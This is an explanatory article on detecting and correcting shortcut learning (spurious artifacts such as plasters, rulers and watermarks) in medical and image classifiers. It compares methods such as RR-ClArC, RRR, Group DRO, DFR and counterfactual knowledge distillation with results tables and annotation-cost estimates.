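| Corrected so far | Attribution: marker | Attribution: plaster | Attribution: ruler | Poisoned accuracy: marker | Poisoned accuracy: plaster | Poisoned accuracy: ruler | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Marker, plaster | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.7 |
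| Marker, plaster, ruler | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 |

Attribution fell for all three artifacts, and accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. Accuracy on the poisoned test sets rose by only about three points for plasters and rulers and less than one for skin markers. Correcting the skin marker also reduced attribution on plasters by ten points, probably because some of the network's units respond to both. The marker's share of attribution rose slightly in the last round despite its penalty, so a developer should remeasure every earlier artifact after each round.

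After the first round, SpRAy found a cluster of plaster images, which disappeared once the network was corrected for plasters. The researchers saw no new shortcuts emerge, but they warn that this could happen if more of the network were retrained, though strong shortcuts may require changes to more than the last layer.

### Finding shortcuts in medical data

The 2025 extension in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* focuses on finding and labelling affected samples. Pahde and colleagues tested it on three image datasets and one dataset of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through several channels called leads.

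| Data set | Samples | Task | Real artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 | Type of skin lesion | Plasters, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle like a microscope's, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | 10,662 | Disease in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp, in 10% of diseased samples |
| CheXpert (subset) | 28,878 | Enlarged heart on chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness, in 10% of enlarged hearts |
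| PTB-XL | 21,837 | Heart conditions from ECGs | None studied | Constant signal in one lead, in 50% of samples with a thickened left ventricle |

SpRAy originally compared pixel maps, so it could miss an artifact whose position varied. The extension also applies SpRAy to attributions at deeper layers, as Anders and colleagues had done. Images with rulers formed a clear cluster at a deeper layer of ResNet50 but were scattered among the other images when SpRAy compared pixel maps.

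The same idea works for units: the software compares how much each unit contributes across all the images and looks for outliers. Another method, DORA, compares units by how strongly they respond to one another's preferred inputs. On melanoma images, these searches found units that respond to rulers, white hairs and a bluish tint.

Searching for outliers fails when a shortcut is common. In the ECG data, the inserted signal appeared in half of the affected class, and SpRAy grouped those samples together but did not mark them as outliers. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) instead divide the predictions for a class into a few typical strategies, including common ones. One strategy covered 50% of the test samples and clearly relied on the inserted signal.

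SpRAy found a distinct cluster of the X-rays with extra brightness, but example images did not clearly show that any particular unit responded to brightness. PCX failed to isolate the timestamp in a vision transformer trained on HyperKvasir. No single search method worked in every case, so a developer should try several. An expert then has to decide whether an unusual strategy is a shortcut or a valid response to a rare condition.

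### Using the direction to repair the labels

The search usually finds only some of the affected samples. To find more, the software computes a CAV from them and gives every sample x a bias score:

s = v · a(x).

In the toy model, with v = (0, 1), the score is 3 for a lesion with a plaster and 0 for one without. A partly visible plaster might score 1, still above all the clean images. A person inspects the highest-scoring samples that have no artifact label and corrects any labeling mistakes. The software then recomputes the CAV, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. A variant of the score uses attributions for one class instead of activations, which helps if the concept is a shortcut for that class but valid evidence for another.

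For this search, Pahde and colleagues used CAVs from linear classifiers, which separate the samples better than signal-CAVs do.

They measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every sample with the artifact ranks above every sample without it. For pacemakers in VGG16, the CAV scored 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth, where the best single unit scored 0.52. CAVs usually did better than single units, but in the last block of ResNet50 one unit scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV 0.77. Some high-scoring images that seemed to be errors did contain a ruler or pacemaker that the existing labels had missed.

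The automatic masks were less accurate. The researchers scored each one by dividing the area it shared with the true mask by the total area the two covered. The best score was 0.68 for timestamps but 0.16 for the black circle, because the networks responded only to its edge. In VGG16, RRR with automatic masks still raised accuracy on images with the circle from 25% to 73%, the same as with true masks, perhaps because the penalty needs to cover only the part the network uses. In ResNet50, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with automatic masks and to 51% with true masks.

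### Results by correction method

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, after the researchers inserted the artifact into all test images. RRR used true masks, so it could not be applied to brightness, which has no location. Reactive P-ClArC removes the artifact direction only when a condition holds, such as the CAV detecting the artifact.

| Network | Method | Black circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
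|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 25 | 67 | 53 |
| VGG16 | RRR | 73 | 96 | – |
| VGG16 | RR-ClArC | 64 | 95 | 82 |
| VGG16 | Reactive P-ClArC | 59 | 89 | 78 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 28 | 62 | 44 |
| ResNet50 | RRR | 51 | 82 | – |
| ResNet50 | RR-ClArC | 76 | 96 | 79 |
| ResNet50 | Reactive P-ClArC | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 27 | 42 | 25 |
| Vision transformer | RRR | 59 | 54 | – |
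| Vision transformer | RR-ClArC | 31 | 42 | 31 |
| Vision transformer | Reactive P-ClArC | 30 | 42 | 32 |

RR-ClArC was the best method for ResNet50, and for both older networks it brought accuracy on brightened X-rays to within three percentage points of the accuracy on clean ones. RRR was better for VGG16 when the artifact occupied a specific part of the image. Ordinary P-ClArC, which changes every image, reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%.

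With the signal inserted into the ECGs, the uncorrected network wrongly diagnosed a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the samples without one, even though its overall accuracy was 94%. RRR reduced the false positive rate to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%.

The vision transformer was much harder to correct. RR-ClArC reduced the model's average sensitivity along the black-circle direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The CAV may have captured only part of the artifact's effect, as with the collars in CelebA. RRR helped more, but it requires a mask. No method raised accuracy on brightened X-rays above 32%, compared with 80% on clean ones.

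## What the feedback costs and cheaper ways to get it

Masks helped the vision transformer more than concept directions did, but they are also the slowest kind of feedback to produce. The methods covered so far ask very different things of people:

| Feedback | Used for | Who can give it | Must someone know the shortcut first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask per image | Right-reason penalties on pixels | Anyone for a plaster, a specialist if the artifact touches diseased tissue | Yes to outline the artifact, no to outline the object |
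| Box per image | The same penalties, less precisely | As for masks | As for masks |
| Artifact label per sample | A-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Anyone for a visible object, a specialist for a subtle trace | Yes |
| Verdict per concept | FIND, ProtoPDebug, CBDebug | Laypeople for background patches, specialists for signs of disease | No, the model supplies the candidates |
| Marked words | Penalties on words, training with rationales | Any fluent reader for everyday texts | Yes for words to ignore, no for words that justify the label |
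| One sentence per class | Corrections that a second model works out for each image | A specialist who can put the criteria into words | Not in principle |

### The hours for 10,000 images

Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, estimated 1 second for a yes-or-no label and 79 seconds for the outline of one object. The second figure comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where 1,000 outlines took 22 hours of work. Cheng, Parkhi and Kirillov (2021), in *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation*, give 7 seconds for a box. If each image needs one mark, the totals are:

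| Feedback | Per image | 10,000 images | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 79.2 seconds | 220 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Box | 7 seconds | 19 hours | 12 minutes |
| Artifact label | 1 second | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |

Only images with the artifact need a mask. If 45% of the images have a plaster, as in ISIC, labelling all 10,000 and then masking the 4,500 with plasters takes about 102 hours.

Annotating only 1% of the images divides each total by 100, but this limits masks more than labels. A hundred masks penalize the shortcut only in those hundred images, while a hundred labels can be enough to compute a CAV, which RR-ClArC then uses to apply its penalty to all 10,000 images, provided the sample contains enough positive examples. With plasters in 45% of the images, the sample would contain about 45 positive examples, more than the 30 that sufficed in some of the original CAV experiments.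 An artifact present in 1% of the images would appear in only about one sampled image.

These times are for ordinary workers and familiar objects, so a radiologist outlining a faint shadow may need much longer. Software has since made masks faster to draw. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced a model that outlines objects from clicks, and with its help the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 masks take 39 hours. Its successor, *SAM 2* (2024), cut the time per video frame from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds, but the gain would be smaller for separate photographs, which have no previous frame to carry an outline over from.

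Giving annotators machine proposals does not always save time. In a video test in *SAM 3* (2025), annotators who started from proposals took 40% longer than those who started from scratch, but they found 9% more objects.

### Coarse boxes and a few annotated images

The main evidence that rough feedback can suffice for right-reason training comes from Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They drew on boxes around the objects and rewarded the network for keeping its attribution inside them:

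L_expl = −Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺,

where A⁺ is the positive part of the attribution map and M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Suppose the bird receives 3 units of attribution, the background inside the box 1 and the background outside it 4. The fraction is then 4/8 = 0.5, and it reaches 1 if all the attribution outside the box moves to the bird. The loss does not ask the network to use the background inside the box. An older loss, L1, does, because it pushes the attribution to fill the whole box evenly.

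This difference matters when the boxes are too large. Rao and colleagues enlarged them by up to 50%, which hardly affected training with the new loss but made the results with L1 clearly worse. When they annotated only 25 images, 1% of the training set, in a collection of everyday photographs, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3. With 10% of the images annotated, the results were close to those with full annotation.

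The accuracy results on Waterbirds are more informative than the maps, because better maps do not guarantee a better model. In the version used, the background always matched the bird during training. Boxes on 1% of the images raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. This is a real gain for very little work, but the result is only about 6 points above the 50% that random guessing would reach.

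Whether a large box is acceptable also depends on what it surrounds. A loose box around a bird leaves some background unpenalized, but one around a plaster would penalize the skin next to it and perhaps the lesion. Boxes that cut off part of the object cause the same problem, and the users who corrected the face detector often drew such boxes.

In *Did You Get What You Paid For?* (2022), Kim, Jang and colleagues compared boxes with precise outlines on 121,356 chest X-rays annotated by radiologists. They trained networks to detect ten abnormalities and to locate them as a second task. The average AUC was 0.937 with labels alone, 0.958 with boxes and 0.959 with outlines, so the extra precision of outlines barely improved classification. With about 12,000 images, neither boxes nor outlines helped. The study did not concern shortcuts, but it suggests that a developer with a limited budget should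 rarely pay for exact contours. *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning Based Segmentation Models* (2023) similarly found that, even for models that draw outlines, boxes converted into masks by Segment Anything were often better value than masks drawn by hand.

### Marking the reasons in a text

Text annotators must read a document to label it, so they have already done part of the work of finding reasons for the label. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) measured how much time it takes to mark those reasons as well. Four annotators classified film reviews as positive or negative, and for some reviews they also highlighted the passages that justified the label. Labeling with highlighting took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long per kilobyte of text as labeling alone, depending on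 the annotator.

The software made copies of each review with one highlighted passage removed and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, 1,600 reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. In the time it took to label and highlight the reviews, annotators could have labelled roughly twice as many without highlighting, so the relevant comparison is with a classifier trained on that larger set.

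That classifier was trained only on the reviews. A pretrained network may gain less. In 2025, Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT with rationales on a different task, detecting hate speech, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

### From one description per class to a mask for each image

A large vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can draw up the corrections instead of a person. In the method of Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, an expert writes a short description of each class. For malignant lesions, it mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours. The software then does the following:

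1. **Select images.** It picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to make predictions confident.
2. **Divide the attribution map.** It groups the pixels with positive attribution into a fixed number of clusters by their position, giving more weight to pixels with higher attribution.
3. **Criticize.** The vision-language model receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the class description, and writes an assessment of whether each cluster covers relevant evidence.
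4. **Judge.** A language model converts this assessment into a yes or no for each cluster.
5. **Retrain.** The rejected clusters form the mask for the RRR penalty, and the software fine-tunes the classifier on a mixture of masked and ordinary training images.

The first step picks the images with the most confident predictions, whereas active learning usually picks those with the least confident. The researchers tested the method on knee X-rays in which letters marking the left or right leg appeared mostly with healthy knees. The usual rule would have failed here because the letters appeared in only 2% of the images with the least confident predictions, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 56% of the images with the most confident predictions.

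On Decoy MNIST, the method came close to the results with true masks. The second medical test used skin lesions, with bandages as the shortcut. The 2025 version of *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Data set | Images with automatic masks | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Group average: before | Group average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
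| Knee X-rays | 256 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| Skin lesions | 1,024 | 23.0 | 44.6 | 74.0 | 74.9 |

Drawing the 1,024 skin masks by hand would take about 23 hours at COCO's rate. But in both two-class tasks, accuracy on the worst group stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither classifier would be safe to use.

### How the helper's mistakes affect the classifier

Koebler and colleagues repeated the knee experiment with different OpenAI models as the helper. Verdict accuracy measures how well the helper's verdicts identify the clusters that contain a letter.

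| Helper | Verdict accuracy (%) | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 9 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 20 ± 9 |

Even the poor helper produced about half the gain of the perfect one. This is plausible if most of its errors were overlooked letters, because the other masks still push the classifier away from the letters. RRR had earlier needed only a few dozen masks on a simple task. Rejecting a cluster that covers diseased bone would do more harm, since the penalty would then suppress valid evidence. The verdict accuracy does not show how often the helper made this kind of error.

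The gain depends on the clusters as well as the verdicts. When the researchers used Segment Anything instead of the attribution maps to divide the images, verdict accuracy stayed at 87% but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points. The software often put the letter and part of the knee into one segment, so no verdict on that segment could be right. How the map is presented can also change the helper's error rate. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), 86% of GPT-4o-mini's assessments were correct when the image showed only the regions the classifier relied on, compared with 76% when a heat map covered the image. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 79% and 54%.

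Errors do more damage when data are scarce. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers introduced random errors that lowered the labels' F1 to 0.80. With all 121,356 images, AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.929, but with about 12,000 it fell from 0.904 to 0.732. A helper's errors, however, are unlikely to be random. If it never recognizes a certain style of letter, no mask will penalize that letter, and more images will not solve the problem.

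Some methods automate part of the feedback. Enouen and Galhotra had a language model judge the concepts in CBDebug, and Pahde and colleagues derived masks from concept directions. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) also had a language model describe each class by listing typical features, such as "long beak". They marked these features in the images with Grounded-SAM, which finds objects from a text description, and fine-tuned vision transformers to place their attribution on them. The method used 1,500 ImageNet images and no manual annotation, and it improved accuracy on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches and objects in odd positions.

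A language model may have learned the same associations as the classifier. Elisha and colleagues mention water as useful context for recognising a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included water would reward the classifier for relying on the shortcut. Their software discards features that it rarely finds in images of the class, but water would easily pass that test.

### Generating new images from people's concepts

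In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (AACA), Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026) use feedback to change the training data. They trained a network to recognise twelve kinds of indoor scene. Crowd workers looked at 240 images with their attribution maps and wrote down what had misled the network and what it should have used. In one example, the network mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and the worker named a camera as the valid concept.

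The software keeps the ten most frequent concepts per class and prompts an image generator for, say, a photo of an art studio containing a camera. It then selects generated images that the network is uncertain about and that look least like the misleading concepts, adds them to the training set and retrains the network. The original network was 86.75% accurate. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after adding different numbers of images.

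| Source of the concepts | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, images not selected | 86.91 | 87.57 | 86.44 | 85.25 |
| People, images selected | 87.36 | 88.52 | 89.92 | 89.04 |
| GPT-4 | 86.91 | 86.56 | 87.42 | 87.21 |

Chai and colleagues conclude that people are still necessary because GPT-4 produced only general concepts such as "computer" where people wrote "laptop". The table only partly supports this. They do not mention selecting the images for the GPT-4 test, and without selection, the human concepts did worse than GPT-4's at 1,500 and 2,000 images. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

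These figures also don't show that the network relies less on leather bags. The researchers measured overall accuracy, without measuring it separately for each group or using a poisoned test set, and extra images can raise accuracy for other reasons. A camera doesn't make a room an art studio either, so a network trained on many generated studios with cameras could learn a new shortcut.

### Finding a shortcut and labelling it

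The annotation times above assume that somebody already knows what to mark. If discovering the shortcut takes time D and annotating each of n samples takes time t, the total is D + n·t. When labelling is quick, most of this time goes to discovery. Suppose an expert studies clusters of attribution maps for two hours before recognising a plaster as the problem. This adds less than 1% to the time needed to draw 10,000 masks by hand, but it is 72 times the time needed for 100 artifact labels.

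Looking through a small random sample does not reliably reduce D. If an artifact appears in 1% of the images, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains the artifact, a person must suspect that the network uses it. AACA paid crowd workers $1.35 per task to make this kind of judgement, or $10.65 an hour on average. This implies about seven and a half minutes per task, compared with one second to label a known artifact.

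The vision-language method saves labelling time, but in the published tests people still had to find the shortcuts first. Koebler and colleagues' instructions to the helper named bandages, letters or corner squares as spurious. The skin experiment nevertheless suggests how class descriptions could help with unknown shortcuts. The helper rejected every cluster outside the lesion, including some that covered only shadows or reflections, which the instructions had not listed. This works when the valid evidence has a clear boundary. On the knee X-rays, the helper could not identify which parts of the joint mattered, and it rejected only the clusters with the letters named in its instructions.

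## Comparison with training that uses group labels

Artifact labels collected to compute a CAV can also serve as group labels, because an image's class and artifact label together determine its group, such as malignant lesions without plaster. Researchers who work on group robustness train on these labels directly, without using explanations, so the two approaches can be compared by how much each improves the classifier with the same labels.

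### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so a group with 1% of the images has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. An earlier algorithm updated the network on the worst group alone at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version gives each group a weight q_g and repeatedly multiplies it by exp(η·ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the group's current loss and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in the next update of the network.

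Suppose the toy skin-lesion data did include a few malignant lesions with plasters, and the classifier has weights (1, 1). The table shows one update with η = 1, starting from equal group weights. A positive gradient means training lowers w2, the weight on plasters.

| Group | Share of images | Loss | New group weight | Gradient for w2: ordinary | Gradient for w2: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
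| Benign, plaster | 49% | 0.02 | 0.08 | -0.026 | -0.005 |
| Benign, no plaster | 1% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Malignant, plaster | 1% | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.026 | 1.826 |
| Malignant, no plaster | 49% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the many benign images with plasters cancel the effect of the few malignant ones, so this step leaves w2 at 1. Group DRO lowers w2 sharply.

A large network can memorise the few malignant lesions with plasters. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups changes almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut. With the usual settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reached 88.3% when the researchers prevented memorisation by stopping training early, and 86.7% when they instead used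 a penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger than usual.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

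### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, assumes that the network has learned the valid evidence but that its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. It freezes everything before the last layer and refits that layer on a balanced set B with equally many images from each group:

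min_W (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(W·φ(x), y),

where φ(x) is the input to the last layer and W is that layer's weights. In the toy model, φ(x) is (a1, a2). With one image from each group, the pull of the benign lesion with a plaster and that of the malignant one cancel at w2 = 0, whatever the value of w1.

The smallest group limits the size of B, so a balanced subset of the Waterbirds training images can contain at most 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. The images in B should also be new to the network, because it may have memorised the images it was trained on. According to Delzer and Bender, DFR with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set did about as well as Group DRO in DFR's original tests.

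Several methods need fewer group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first network, collects the training images it gets wrong, and gives those images more weight when training a second network. This needs group labels for at most a small validation set. The first network must not memorise the training images, because the method relies on its mistakes on them. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) refits only the last layer and gives more weight to the examples that the original network predicts poorly.

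Some of DFR's benefit may not come from the group labels. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that in some cases much of the gain came from balancing the classes alone. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* notes that refitting can improve worst-group accuracy even on an imbalanced held-out set.

### When a group has no images

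Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and DFR needs enough labelled images from every group. A CAV needs only a sample of images from a single class, some with the artifact and some without.

No malignant lesion in ISIC has a plaster, so Group DRO would have only three groups. In the toy model, the highest loss among these groups is 0.31 under both the weights (1, 1) and the sound weights (1, 0), so the method's objective does not favor the sound ones. DFR cannot build its balanced set without examples from the fourth group. RR-ClArC, which penalizes the network's sensitivity along the CAV, can still compute the plaster direction from benign lesions.

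Each additional artifact doubles the number of groups in training that uses group labels. Eight classes of skin lesion and three artifacts make 8 × 2³ = 64 groups, while the concept methods need only three directions, one for each artifact.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Another way to deal with an empty group is to create images for it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) proposed this after a study of a network that sorted ovarian follicles in rat tissue into "primordial" and "growing". The valid criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg. Attribution maps showed that the network was not using this criterion, but not what it used instead. The researchers then used software to edit the images until the network changed its answer. The software made primordial follicles larger without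 adding cells, which showed that the shortcut was size.

An edited image of this kind is called a counterfactual. Changing pixels directly along the gradient often produces invisible noise that changes the network's prediction, so the software edits the image with an image generator, which keeps the result realistic. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher compares each original with its edited version and decides whether the true class has changed.

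In the toy model, a malignant lesion without a plaster is at (-1, 0). The software searches for an edit that changes the classifier's output to "benign". It adds a plaster, which moves the lesion to (-1, 3) and gives "benign" a probability of 0.88. The teacher sees that the lesion is still malignant, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with the label "malignant". This creates an example for the missing group. If the software had changed the lesion itself, the teacher would have agreed that the class had changed. The 2023 version of CFKD also trained on such images, but later versions discard them because they mostly fall into groups that are already large. The process can be repeated after retraining.

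The teacher does not have to know the shortcut in advance or label any groups, but must be able to classify the images correctly. But Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so the teacher would have to give 4,000 verdicts for 1,000 images. This would take 67 minutes at one second per verdict, the rate for simple artifact labels, and comparing two tissue images surely takes longer.

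CFKD's results depend on both the teacher's verdicts and the image editor. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a human teacher improved the network, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. On tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred editor. With three other editors, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

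### Five data sets in nine settings

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods on tasks with two classes and one shortcut:

- **Squares:** these are the dark and bright squares described earlier, with background brightness as the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** the task is to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, and the shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
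- **Blond:** the task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, and the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is the colour cast of the hospital's equipment.
- **Follicles:** the task and the shortcut are those of the follicle study above.

The first four data sets each had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, so there were two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98% to 2%, so there was only one minority group. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images in total, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

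All methods started from the same ResNet-18 networks, which had been trained in the ordinary way. The next table shows average group accuracy on the test set, in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods received true group labels. P-ClArC, which projects the CAV out of the activations, included some fine-tuning in this comparison.

| Setting | Ordinary | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
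|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
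| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine settings. RR-ClArC beat Group DRO in eight, by 1.5 points or less in three of them and by 9 to 18 points in the other five.

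RR-ClArC again does better than Group DRO on worst-group accuracy, winning in seven settings, tying in one and losing in one. CFKD leads less often on this measure, with the best result in four settings. On symmetric Smiling, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods, but at 51.2% this was no better than guessing.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not determine why, because judging the edited tissue images requires a pathologist's knowledge.

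### Labels from SpRAy

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. They had to drop four settings because the labels were too poor: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. The next table covers the other five. Label accuracy is the percentage of artifact labels that were correct in the group where SpRAy did worst. The other columns show average group accuracy, also in percent.

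| Setting | Label accuracy | Group DRO: true labels | Group DRO: SpRAy | RR-ClArC: true labels | RR-ClArC: SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0 | 56.3 | 59.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 63.4 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

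RR-ClArC now beat Group DRO only on the two versions of Squares, where the labels were nearly perfect. On Follicles, it did worse than the uncorrected network. CFKD needs no group labels, so its results stayed the same, and it was best in four of the five settings.

Even these labels took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers tried many network layers and settings, then outlined clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

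In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in Blond it often grouped them by background colour. Both patterns may have been real shortcuts in these small samples, but the clusters could not supply labels for the intended shortcut. The watermark in Smiling was also surprisingly hard for SpRAy, given that the method became known for finding a source tag on horse pictures. That tag was either present or absent, whereas every image in Smiling had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

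### Choosing a model with two validation images

Poor labels do not explain all the differences in these results. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's average group accuracy differed by 7 points between the two sets of labels, and its worst-group accuracy differed by 22 (53.6% against 75.2%). Differences of a few points in this study therefore mean little.

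Much of this instability comes from choosing among the corrected networks. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for each ClArC method and kept the network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. When a minority group has only two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

Trying many settings makes it likely that a poor network will score well by chance. Suppose 20 poor networks each classify 30% of the images in a minority group correctly. Each has a 9% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. If their errors were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did so, and that network could then be chosen over a better one that missed an image.

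In several cases, the study did not select the best network available. P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond scored best on the validation images with a projection after the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest with one after the sixth. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC networks would have done about as well as the one chosen with true labels, but it was not ranked first. Group DRO's results may be more consistent because it has fewer settings to tune, and so fewer chances for a setting to score well on validation by luck.

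CFKD uses a different criterion, feedback accuracy, which is the share of validation-set counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on data without the shortcut, while ordinary validation accuracy did not. However, measuring feedback accuracy requires more verdicts from the teacher.

A developer who uses group labels should save more minority images for validation, because accuracy measured on only a few images is imprecise. If a network classifies half of a group's images correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 35 percentage points with 2 images and 5 percentage points with 100.

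### How far the design favours the concept methods

Several choices in the 2026 study worked against the methods that use group labels. DFR had to refit the last layer on images from the original training set, and it had only 32 of them in every setting except Follicles. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR gained 10 points there and came second.

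Group DRO is normally used to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender used it to correct one that was already trained. In seven of the nine settings, that network already classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO does little under this condition, so Delzer and Bender used a strong penalty on the weights to counter it. They chose the design so that every method would start from the same network and data. It is a fair test of how to repair an existing model with very few minority images, but weaker evidence about which method to use when training a new one.

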